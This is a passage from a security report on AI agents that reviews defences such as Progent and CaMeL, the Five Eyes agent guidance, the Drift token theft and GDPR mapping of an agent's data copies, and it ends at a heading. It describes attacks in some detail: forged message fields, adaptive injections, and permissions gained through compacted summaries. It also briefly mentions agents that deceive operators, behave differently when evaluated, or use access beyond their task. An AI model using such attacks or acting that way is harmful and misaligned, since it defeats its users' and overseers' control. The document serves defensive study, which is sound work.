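Shi and colleagues devised and tried three adaptive attacks, some of which included instructions for the policy-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test, using a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times.

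The adaptive attack, written by hand, presented the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the policy-writing model to add the action to the rules.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

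An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the harmless wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They call the result one small data point, from one defence, one weak model and one attack template. They did not try attacks optimised using the model's internal numbers, or attacks that use only permitted tools. The workspace results cannot be used to judge Progent, because the model ignored the attacks there even without a defence. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

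In this test, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Much of this may be due to the small model's poor policies, since GPT-4o's task completion fell only slightly with Progent.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent against a stronger attacker. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each attack over six rounds, given only how often each version had succeeded. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. The injection detector PIGuard had stopped every standard attack on this agent, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Of the five defences that had kept the standard attack's success rate low on this model, only Progent kept that rate from rising when the attacks were rewritten. Progent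 reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points.

The difference was largest for vague requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list". Three detectors and filters let through 46% to 54% of the adapted attacks on such tasks, because a planted item looks like any other item on the list. Progent let through no more than 11%. Its policies for these requests often allowed only tools that read data, so the attacker's wording made no difference. The agent also couldn't do the genuine items on the list until a policy update allowed the tools they required.

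This is better evidence than the June test, but the attacker did not know which defence the agent was using. The attackers who broke the twelve model-level defences knew which one they faced and could design their attacks for it.

### Harm that the rules allow

Each rule applies to one call at a time, so the refund policy would allow ten refunds of €45 for the same kettle unless an update removed the permission after the first or the payment system kept its own total. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires.

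Data can also leave through a permitted channel. If a rule lets the agent send messages to Alice with any text, a planted instruction can make the agent send her a confidential salary list. Progent checks the recipient but doesn't track where the text came from, whereas CaMeL's labels would show whether Alice may read the list. An administrator could forbid certain words in messages, but the agent could rephrase or encode the text.

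Progent doesn't check the text an agent shows its user, because showing text involves no tool call. It therefore wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, which leaked data through Copilot's answer.

Rules for general-purpose tools are also hard to write. A command line accepts almost any text as its argument, and checking the command alone doesn't reveal what a script will do. Blocking such commands makes a coding agent much less useful.

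### When a model writes the policy

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares human-written policies with policies written by GPT-4o. The attack figures below are averages over three benchmarks, except the figure for human-written policies, which covers only two of them. The task and time figures come from AgentDojo alone.

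| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Time per task, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 80.4% | Same |
| Written by people | 0% | 72.2% | 0.8 times |
| Written by a model | 4.6% | 77.3% | 3.3 times |

The people who wrote the policies knew the benchmarks well, so a company should not expect a 0% success rate for attacks that nobody anticipated. Their policies were also stricter, and the agent completed fewer tasks.

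One failure involved a request to pay a bill stored in a file. The model's policy correctly limited which file the agent could read, but it allowed payments to any recipient. Progent enforced this policy without error, and an instruction planted in the bill redirected the money. A stricter policy would have needed the payee's name or account number, which the user hadn't given. ROPE handled a similar request by refusing to pay a genuine electricity bill.

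*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that the model may also loosen a good policy later, when it updates the rules after tool results containing hostile text. The solver would detect the looser rules, but that helps only if someone then refuses the update.

### Agent Data Injection

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted false data disguised as information that the agent has reason to trust, whereas most attacks in this field plant instructions.

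An email tool returns each message in a fixed format, with separate fields for the sender and the body. The mail service fills in the sender, but whoever wrote the message controls the body. In the attack, the body contains an imitation of the punctuation that separates messages, followed by what looks like a second message from Alice. Ordinary software correctly treats all of this as one email, but a language model often reads it as two, even when the imitation is inexact. The agent then continues the user's task as if Alice had written the false message.

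The researchers demonstrated such attacks on real products. Coding agents including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI treated a stranger's comment as advice from a software project's maintainer and ran the command it recommended. The agents asked the user for permission first, but their explanation repeated the mistake, so the command looked legitimate.

Choi and colleagues then added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and tested defences with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without added defences, the newer model resisted familiar attacks well, and the benchmark's ordinary planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time. But the disguised data succeeded 49.1% of the time.

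| Defence | Disguised-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Progent stopped an attack when a rule limited the value that the attacker had falsified. For example, a false order record might list the kettle at €450, but the refund agent still couldn't refund more than €50. If no rule limited the value, Progent didn't block the call.

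Strict tracking stopped every attack but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than half. CaMeL's normal setting let through 23.1% of attacks because a programming error dropped the labels from values that the quarantined model had extracted. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's designers. Random codes are a lightweight alternative to both systems. The software adds an unpredictable code to each field name, and an attacker who can't guess the code can't convincingly forge the field. This works less well when the agent processes a whole list, for example by adding up transactions, because it may include a forged entry without checking the field names.

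### Permissions after a summary

An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context window. The harness then has a model summarise the earlier text, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies how compaction affects permissions.

Progent derives its policy from the user's message. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that researchers recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted its summary of the conversation as a user message. But the summary also covers emails and documents, including anything an attacker wrote in them. A policy derived from it can therefore give the attacker's text the user's authority.

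Progent is designed to derive a policy once per session, which avoids this problem but makes later requests hard to fulfil. With a frozen policy, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when Progent derived a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore used a new policy for each request, so their results apply to a modified Progent.

In one experiment, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, written by the attacker, stated a different account number as plain information. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a newer model wrote the policy, the share fell to 59%. A policy derived from the user's own words never allowed the payment.

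Better summaries solve only part of the problem. The newest models marked planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely marked false data. Fei and colleagues prove that a system that sees only the text can distinguish forged notices from genuine ones only as far as their texts differ, so it must treat identical notices the same way.

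A summary can also omit information that should limit the agent. When the summary left out the attacker's account number, the resulting policy sometimes did not restrict who could be paid. The agent could then read the notice again and pay the attacker.

To solve this, they give the agent the summary but give the policy writer only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates when they arrive and copies unchanged. If a message is missing or altered, the agent gets no permissions, so an attacker can stop the work but can't redirect it. In 40 replayed sessions with attacks, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks when the summary was supplied as a tool result, compared with 27 when nothing had been summarised. The method doesn't help if the user asks the agent to take the account number from the notice.

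In October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex so that its reviewing model attributes summaries to the assistant rather than the user. The researchers' own version of such a filter worked within a single running program, but it accepted old messages that an attacker replayed through a file the agent could write to.

### What a convincing adaptive test would require

Narisetty and colleagues propose a test in which the attacker knows the defence and its policy and optimises attacks against them. The attacker should also try to forge the origin of data, persuade users to approve new permissions, and leak information through side channels. They consider testing attacks that use only permitted tools an important next experiment. The testers would measure how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much the defence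 slows it down. They should repeat the test on several defences and models, with and without access to the models' internal numbers.

The other studies suggest some additions. Sessions should be long enough for the harness to summarise them, and the attacks should include false data as well as instructions. Real people should decide on the approvals, since assuming a careful reviewer makes any defence look better. The people who would write the policies in practice should write them before seeing the attacks.

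Success rates alone would not be enough for the refund agent, because an attacker who knows the limit would ask for €49. The shop would also need to know how much the attacker could collect in a day by sending many plausible complaints, each requesting a refund the rules allow.

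## The Five Eyes guidance on adopting agents

Progent can stop an agent from refunding more than €50, but the shop still has to decide which login the agent uses, who can cancel it and who checks what the agent did. Six cyber security agencies addressed such questions in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. The agencies are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the document as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

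The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

### Five categories of risk

| Category | What can go wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires, or someone steals its identity | A procurement agent can use the finance system, email and contracts |
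| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions only at start-up, or parts of the system are poorly separated | An attacker takes over a support agent's scheduling component, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unwanted way, deceives its operators or follows an attacker's instructions | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
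| Structure | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other an unclear task until resources run short, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or decision caused a result | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and each log covers only part of the process |

The risk categories overlap. In one of the agencies' examples of a behaviour risk, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so, although the insider does not. Checking the insider's permissions would have prevented this without any change in the agent's behaviour.

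The behaviour category also combines attacks with an agent's own bad choices. A filter that detects planted instructions would not have stopped the agent that turned off updates. An organisation can use the five categories as a checklist for finding risks, but it has to work out the cause of each risk before choosing a remedy.

### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The insider, who had fewer rights than the update agent, used it as a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who couldn't overwrite that file directly asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

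The agencies' main example is the procurement agent:

1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only once, at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
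4. The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments on the attacker's behalf.
5. Each action comes from a trusted agent with sufficient rights, so it triggers no alert and the logs look normal.

The finance system in this example checks only whether the agent may approve a payment. It could also check whoever the agent is acting for, and allow only the actions in

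*P*(agent) ∩ *P*(requester)

where *P* is the set of actions each party may take, and ∩ means the actions that belong to both sets. If the compromised tool exists only to look up delivery dates, it has no right to approve payments, so the agent can't approve one at its request.

This check doesn't help when hostile text enters a legitimate request. Suppose a finance manager asks the agent to pay the week's invoices, and the compromised tool supplies a false one. The manager has the right to approve payments, so the check allows the payment. To detect the fraud, the software would have to track where the payee's account number came from, as CaMeL and ROPE do. An agent that works overnight on a schedule may have no requester to check. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists acting "on behalf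 of" someone among the questions NIST wants industry to help answer.

Narrower permissions would limit the loss in either case. The agent could be allowed to pay only existing suppliers, up to a fixed amount, and only when the payment matches an order. A person would then have to handle new suppliers and unusual purchases.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't have to trick the agent. The agencies warn that keys and tokens are easier to steal when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. In August 2025 a thief used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, to take data from many of the companies that used it.

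Drift's owner, Salesloft, let customers connect the chat agent to Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another with a token instead of the user's password. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and obtained customers' tokens.

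Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker then exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems, from 8 August until at least 18 August. Some queries only counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, while others retrieved the records themselves. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other systems, and Google believes the main purpose was to collect these credentials. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). In Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, Google analyst Tyler McLellan explains that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked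 to Drift.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. Salesloft told customers to reconnect the two services, but Krebs on Security (2025) reports that its alert did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. The alert gave customers no reason to search their own records for exposed passwords, and Google did not issue a public warning until six days later, on 26 August. On 28 August, Google extended its warning to every token connected to Drift after finding that the attacker had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

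None of these accounts mentions anyone manipulating the chat agent. The tokens worked directly on Salesforce, so a better-behaved model would have made no difference.

Limited permissions did reduce the damage to email. Larsen and colleagues note that the attacker could access only the Workspace accounts that customers had set up to work with Drift. A Salesforce customer could similarly have restricted Drift to the records it needed, although the agent would then have had less information about the people it was talking to.

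Tokens that expire quickly might have helped less than expected, because the attacker also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret cryptographic key so that a thief who has only the token can't use it. Whether this would have stopped the Drift attacker depends on where Salesloft would have kept the keys. CyberScoop reports that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the cloud environment or why the company stored tokens there.

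### The guardrails in order of use

The agencies make more than 100 recommendations, grouped by whether an organisation is designing, developing, deploying or operating agents. They don't rank the recommendations, so a small company will have to choose among them. As the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) points out, compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms.

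The table lists the main recommendations in the order an organisation might apply them to the procurement agent. The agencies cite no measurements to support their advice, so the evidence comes from the experiments and incidents in earlier sections and from the Drift theft.

| Step | How it would work for the procurement agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity | The agent has its own cryptographic keys, and software refuses any agent that is not in a trusted register | Expert judgement |
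| Short-lived credentials | The agent gets a credential for one payment run, which expires when the run ends | Incidents only (PocketOS and Drift) |
| Authorisation at each request | A central service checks every payment against the current rules | Measured: Progent stopped most attacks on AgentDojo |
| Segmentation | The agent that reads suppliers' emails runs separately from the one that pays them | Measured for related designs, such as Twin Agent |
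| Protected logs | Other software writes the logs, and the agent can't change them | One incident (Drift) |
| Monitoring | An unusual payment triggers an alert or a pause | Measured in part, in Anthropic's experiment with its classifier |
| Phased autonomy | The agent drafts payments at first and later makes small ones itself | Expert judgement |
| Stopping when uncertain | The agent stops and asks a person if an invoice doesn't match an order | Expert judgement, with mixed measurements of how well people review requests |

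A distinct identity mainly helps investigators. Without one, a mail server can't distinguish the inbox assistant's messages from the worker's. NIST says people now commonly share their own credentials with agents. It recommends giving each agent a separate identity, linked to the person or system operating it, so that a log can show which agent acted and for whom. Someone then has to create and delete identities for agents that may exist for only a few minutes.

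An agent's identity doesn't show whether an attacker is steering it. The agencies also recommend cryptographic attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation would detect a replaced program, but an agent following a planted instruction would still pass, because the instruction changes only the text in its context window.

Checking each request matters because permissions change. In the agencies' support-ticket example, the agent keeps using an approval it received at start-up, although someone has since compromised one of its components. A central service can withdraw permission immediately. However, every action then has to wait for that service's answer, and if it fails, the organisation must choose between stopping its agents and letting them run unchecked. (The section on Progent covers the rules themselves, and the one on coding agents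 covers sandboxes, which are another way to separate an agent from other systems.)

The agencies want the agent isolated from its logs, and any request to delete them held until a person has reviewed it. The Drift theft supports this advice. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but this didn't affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still look for evidence of what had been taken. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a way that nobody can tamper with. Ordinary software can record the actions, but its only direct record of intent is what the model writes about itself. A tamper-proof log would not have made the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked any more reliable.

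The agencies recommend monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning and permission changes, but acknowledge that the resulting logs are very large and often repetitive. If an organisation's agents make 20,000 tool calls a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will have 200 false alarms to review each day. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would miss more attacks. The agencies also warn that a monitor tuned to normal behaviour can miss an attacker using a trusted agent's identity.

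NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) goes further on what to do after an alarm. (The US agencies now write "super intelligence" in places where they used to write "artificial intelligence".) Its ten voluntary practices include testing and securing the monitors themselves, shutting down unwanted activity, and checking containment before letting an agent resume. The document covers incidents in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act as it did, a category Anthropic had found missing from NIST's earlier guide. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

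The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and reducing both after failures. They don't specify how much success justifies the next stage. Suppose the procurement agent drafts 300 payments and a person finds no errors. By the rule of thumb from the section on model-level defences, the true error rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. If the agent then makes 1,000 payments a month by itself, up to ten of them could still be wrong. The trial also provides little evidence about attacks unless somebody attacks the agent during it. The agencies also note that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which makes an error-free trial less reassuring.

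The last step is for the agent to stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. If the model decides when it is uncertain, this is only a model-level defence. The agencies note that language models often produce a plausible answer when they lack the knowledge to give a correct one. Ordinary software can use more definite triggers, such as a missing order number, a changed bank account or a failed login. A rule of this kind might have stopped the PocketOS agent when it found a credential that didn't match. Each trigger will also stop some legitimate work, such as a payment to a supplier that has changed banks.

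The agencies also want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions require approval. This is sensible because an attacker who steers the agent could otherwise tell it that no approval is needed. But approval has the weaknesses described in the section on the Rule of Two.

Several other recommendations depend on models. They include an instruction hierarchy, filters for planted instructions, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes. Adaptive attackers have beaten many such filters, and agents that run on the same model and read the same hostile text could all make the same mistake. The agencies recommend these measures only as part of several layers of defence.

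### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies say that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet they begin the document by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. When one of the six, the US agency CISA (2026), announced the guidance, it said that organisations are increasingly integrating agents into "mission-critical environments". The agencies also make some recommendations for riskier uses, such as rules about agents that delete critical records, which an organisation would have little need for if it kept to low-risk tasks.

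In their conclusion, the Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. This suggests that the restriction to low-risk tasks is temporary. But the agencies don't say what would justify a sensitive use, or whether organisations that already use agents in sensitive work should withdraw them.

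They also don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". Read strictly, the rule would exclude the inbox assistant, since almost every office mailbox contains something confidential. It would also exclude uses that NIST is considering for its own demonstration project. Booth and colleagues propose agents that take security actions for an organisation, though they acknowledge that sensitive security data adds risk.

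A low-risk task can come with high-risk access. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a token that worked in production. Drift's chat agent talked to website visitors, but its tokens gave access to customer records. Both tasks might well have passed a review that covered only what the agent was supposed to do. A reviewer should list everything the agent's credentials can reach and judge the risk from that list. The agencies' advice to rate each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility would work well here, provided reviewers also rate actions that nobody intends the agent to take.

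With that addition, the restriction is a good default. An agent that has no access to anything sensitive can do its owner little harm, even if every other control fails. However, the organisation gives up many of the uses people want agents for.

### Old frameworks and missing standards

The agencies argue that organisations should manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. But they call the relevant standards immature, and say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They add that rules designed for people don't always work for agents. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangers that arise when parts of a system interact, because they consider it insufficient to analyse one component at a time.

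These positions are compatible if the established principles are sound but the standards for applying them to agents are incomplete. That was also the common view in the responses that Riggs and colleagues analysed. The Drift theft is good evidence that the principles still matter, since narrow permissions, quick revocation and separate logs are old remedies for stolen credentials. NIST also describes password sharing, long-lived keys and overly broad access as problems that security specialists have faced for decades.

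Other problems fit existing frameworks less well. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. An ordinary access rule covers one file or database at a time, so it wouldn't have stopped the agent in the first section that worked out employees' salaries. Engineers are developing standards for some of these gaps. One, Transaction Tokens, would pass details of the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents, to help ensure that permissions shrink with each delegation.

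Other bodies divide the subject differently. The security non-profit OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It lists specific threats, beginning with attackers who redirect an agent's goal, and has a separate entry for attacks that exploit people's trust in agents. A programmer testing one agent may find this easier to use than the agencies' five categories. The agencies criticise existing threat lists for concentrating on language models, but their further reading includes OWASP's list for agents. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, covers management as well as security. It asks organisations to choose suitable uses and limit the agent's powers in advance, but has no general rule restricting agents to low-risk tasks. It also gives more attention to informing and training users.

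NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. Its February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). A post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The demonstration project is only planned, and its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to single-agent and multi-agent systems, but in August it still listed these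 as proposed use cases.

Even when finished, the identity project will not cover two situations in this report. Booth and colleagues exclude systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, as Copilot did when researchers found EchoLeak. They also postpone work on external agents from untrusted sources, so an agency like Services Australia will need other advice on recognising an unknown agent that visits its website.

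## Mapping an agent's data under the GDPR

Unlike the Five Eyes guidance, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines the data it covers. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person. An organisation that uses personal data must know why it needs the data, where the data goes, who receives it and when to delete it. For risky uses, the organisation must work this out before it starts.

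For an agent, the answers depend largely on the software around the model, because that software makes most of the copies. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO, concluded in a January 2026 report that the "specific design and architecture" of an agent affects how data protection law applies. (The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with much the same structure.)

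### An invented insurance claim

This example is invented, including the people, suppliers and retention periods. A German insurer uses an agent to prepare motor claims. On 2 March a customer, Jana Keller, emails about a collision and names a witness. She attaches a repair estimate, a photo showing the other car's number plate, and a doctor's letter about her neck injury.

The agent reads the email, looks up her policy in the claims database and searches the insurer's documents for relevant rules. It sends this material to a language model in the US, which drafts a reply and recommends a payment. A claims handler checks both, so the GDPR's limits on purely automated decisions (covered in the next section) are less of an obstacle. The agent keeps notes for the next time Keller writes.

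Her email contains personal data about at least four people, including the other driver, the witness and the doctor. The letter also contains health data, one of the "special categories" that an organisation may use only if it meets a condition in Article 9. Here the likely condition is that the insurer needs the letter to settle a legal claim.

### Who is responsible for each copy

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller for Keller's claim, and remains so when it uses an agent to do the work. When the ICO turned its attention to agents in October 2026, Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

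An outside service's role under the GDPR depends on what the agent sends it and what the service does with it, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD). If the insurer's agent asks a price service what a replacement door costs, and the service can't link the question to anyone, the service has no role. If it keeps a search history for each claims handler, it becomes a processor, because the history is personal data about the handler. The model provider is a processor because it receives Keller's email. The other driver's insurer is a controller in its own right. In a similar example in the guide, a clinic's agent sends treatment details to an insurance company.

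A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the model provider trained its next model on Keller's letter, the insurer would need a legal ground to share the letter for training, and probably wouldn't have one.

Under Article 28, the insurer needs a contract with each processor. The contract must limit the processor to documented instructions, require it to secure the data and to delete or return the data when the service ends, and let the insurer audit the processor. The processor also needs the insurer's permission to bring in subcontractors. The agent's designers therefore can't launch a tool that receives personal data until its supplier has signed the contract.

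### Following the claim through every copy

The harness first copies Keller's email and attachments into the context window, on a server in Frankfurt. It sends the whole context with every model call. If the task takes eight calls and the doctor's letter arrives after the first, seven requests to the US contain the letter. The provider keeps requests for 30 days to check for abuse, so it stores seven copies of the letter, and the insurer's own prompt log stores seven more.

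Overnight, another program splits new claim documents into passages and adds them to the retrieval store. Each passage has a vector, a list of numbers that lets software search by meaning. If a handler later deletes the letter from the claim file, its passages stay in the retrieval store unless the program also checks for deletions.

The agent then saves a note in its memory: "Keller, neck injury, prefers phone calls." The AEPD describes memory designs ranging from one shared store to separate compartments for each purpose, case and user. With a shared store, the note about Keller's neck could turn up when she applies for life insurance, which is a different purpose from settling a car claim.

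A translation tool receives any foreign-language documents, and a monitoring supplier receives extracts from unusual tool calls. Backups copy most of this data. The AEPD warns that when several agents use the same model service, the service's logs collect information about everyone whose data passes through any of those agents.

The table shows the insurer's map after a review has tightened this first design.

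| Location | Retention | Who can read it | Legal mechanism | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox and claim file, Frankfurt | Statutory record-keeping period | Claims staff, and the agent during the task | Insurance contract (Article 6), legal claims (Article 9) | The agent can open only the current claim |
| Context window, Frankfurt | Until the task ends | The harness and its administrators | Same as the claim file | Software removes text that a step doesn't need |
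| Model provider, US | 30 days | Authorised provider staff, and US authorities with a valid order | Article 28 contract and a transfer mechanism | No training on the data, names replaced by codes |
| Prompt log, Frankfurt | 14 days | Two security engineers | Legitimate interest in security (Article 6) | Health documents removed, separate login |
| Retrieval store, Frankfurt | Until the source document goes | The agent, within the current claim | Same as the claim file | Nightly check for deleted documents |
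| Agent memory, Frankfurt | 90 days after the claim closes | The agent, within the same claim | Same as the claim file | Fixed fields only, no free text |
| Price service, Netherlands | Supplier's choice | The supplier | None needed, as it gets no personal data | Software sends only the car model and part |
| Translation service, Ireland | 24 hours | Authorised supplier staff | Article 28 contract | Approved languages only |
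| Monitoring supplier, Ireland | 30 days | The supplier's analysts | Article 28 contract | Alerts contain a claim number but no message text |
| Backups, Munich | 90 days | Two administrators | Same as the data they copy | Encryption, and deletions repeated after any restore |

The prompt log needs special care. The AEPD accepts legitimate interest as a ground for keeping security records if they are necessary and proportionate. But Article 9 does not include that ground for health data, so the insurer would struggle to justify keeping seven copies of a doctor's letter for debugging.

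### Sending less data

The data minimisation principle in Article 5 limits personal data to what the purpose requires. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the January report, compares limiting an agent's access in this way to least privilege. An organisation shouldn't give an agent access to a database just because the contents might be useful one day.

The AEPD applies the principle to each step as well as to the whole task. In its example, an agent that checks the spelling of an email doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the email needs the name but has no reason to analyse the text. The insurer could have one model call read the doctor's letter and fill in a few fixed fields, such as the date of the injury and the length of treatment. Later calls would receive only those fields, so only one request would contain the letter, instead of seven.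 As with the hotel comparison, the agent would miss anything without a field, such as a remark that the pain began before the accident.

Replacing names with codes before the text leaves Frankfurt also helps. The coded text is still personal data for the insurer, which holds the key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. But the date, street and injury in an accident report would often give the provider such a means, so the insurer should still treat the provider as a processor.

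Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". The controller has to build in suitable measures when it decides how to process data, and the default settings must limit how much data the system uses, how long it keeps the data and who can access it. An agent whose memory stores everything until a user objects therefore has the wrong default. The AEPD suggests switching memory off for high-risk steps, which also stops planted instructions from persisting.

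Some of the people the ICO consulted preferred to give agents wide access from the start, because context improves an agent's work. Others wanted users to grant more access as the agent proved itself. The second approach makes the agent less useful at first, but it fits the law better, since the insurer can use early results to show that the agent needs the extra data.

### Deleting a document sent by mistake

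Suppose Keller also attached her sister's payslip by accident, and on 10 March she asks the insurer to delete it. The insurer has no reason to keep the payslip and must normally respond within one month, by 10 April.

| Copy | Gone from the working system | Gone from the insurer's backups |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox and claim file | 10 March | 8 June |
| Retrieval store | 11 March | 9 June |
| Prompt log | 16 March | 14 June |
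| Model provider | 1 April | Not applicable, as the provider's contract governs its backups |

The insurer's last copy disappears on the latest date in the final column. In general, that date is

max (*d*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)

where *d*ᵢ is the day when copy *i* leaves the working system and *b*ᵢ is the number of days its backups last. By 10 April the insurer can tell Keller that its only remaining copies are in backups, and when those expire. Keeping backups for 30 days would bring the last date forward to 15 April, but would also leave less time to discover that an agent had damaged the database. If the agent's memory accepted free text, a note about the sister's salary might have no deletion date at all.

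Short retention can conflict with security. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old records, up to 54 days after it happened. A company that deletes its prompts after 14 days couldn't do the same. The insurer can reduce this conflict by keeping a separate record for a year of which agent made which tool call on which claim, without the text. Investigators could then see that the agent had opened Keller's file, but not which instruction had led it to do so.

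The AEPD similarly recommends that shared components such as models store little or no content, and that the organisation log content separately for each purpose. It also warns that detailed logging can become excessive surveillance of the employees who use the agent.

A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep model output that it would otherwise have deleted. The requirement to keep new output ended that September. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect business customers who used its models through their own software under a zero data retention agreement. If the insurer's provider offers such an agreement, it protects data better than a promise to delete after 30 days.

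### Security and the 72-hour deadline

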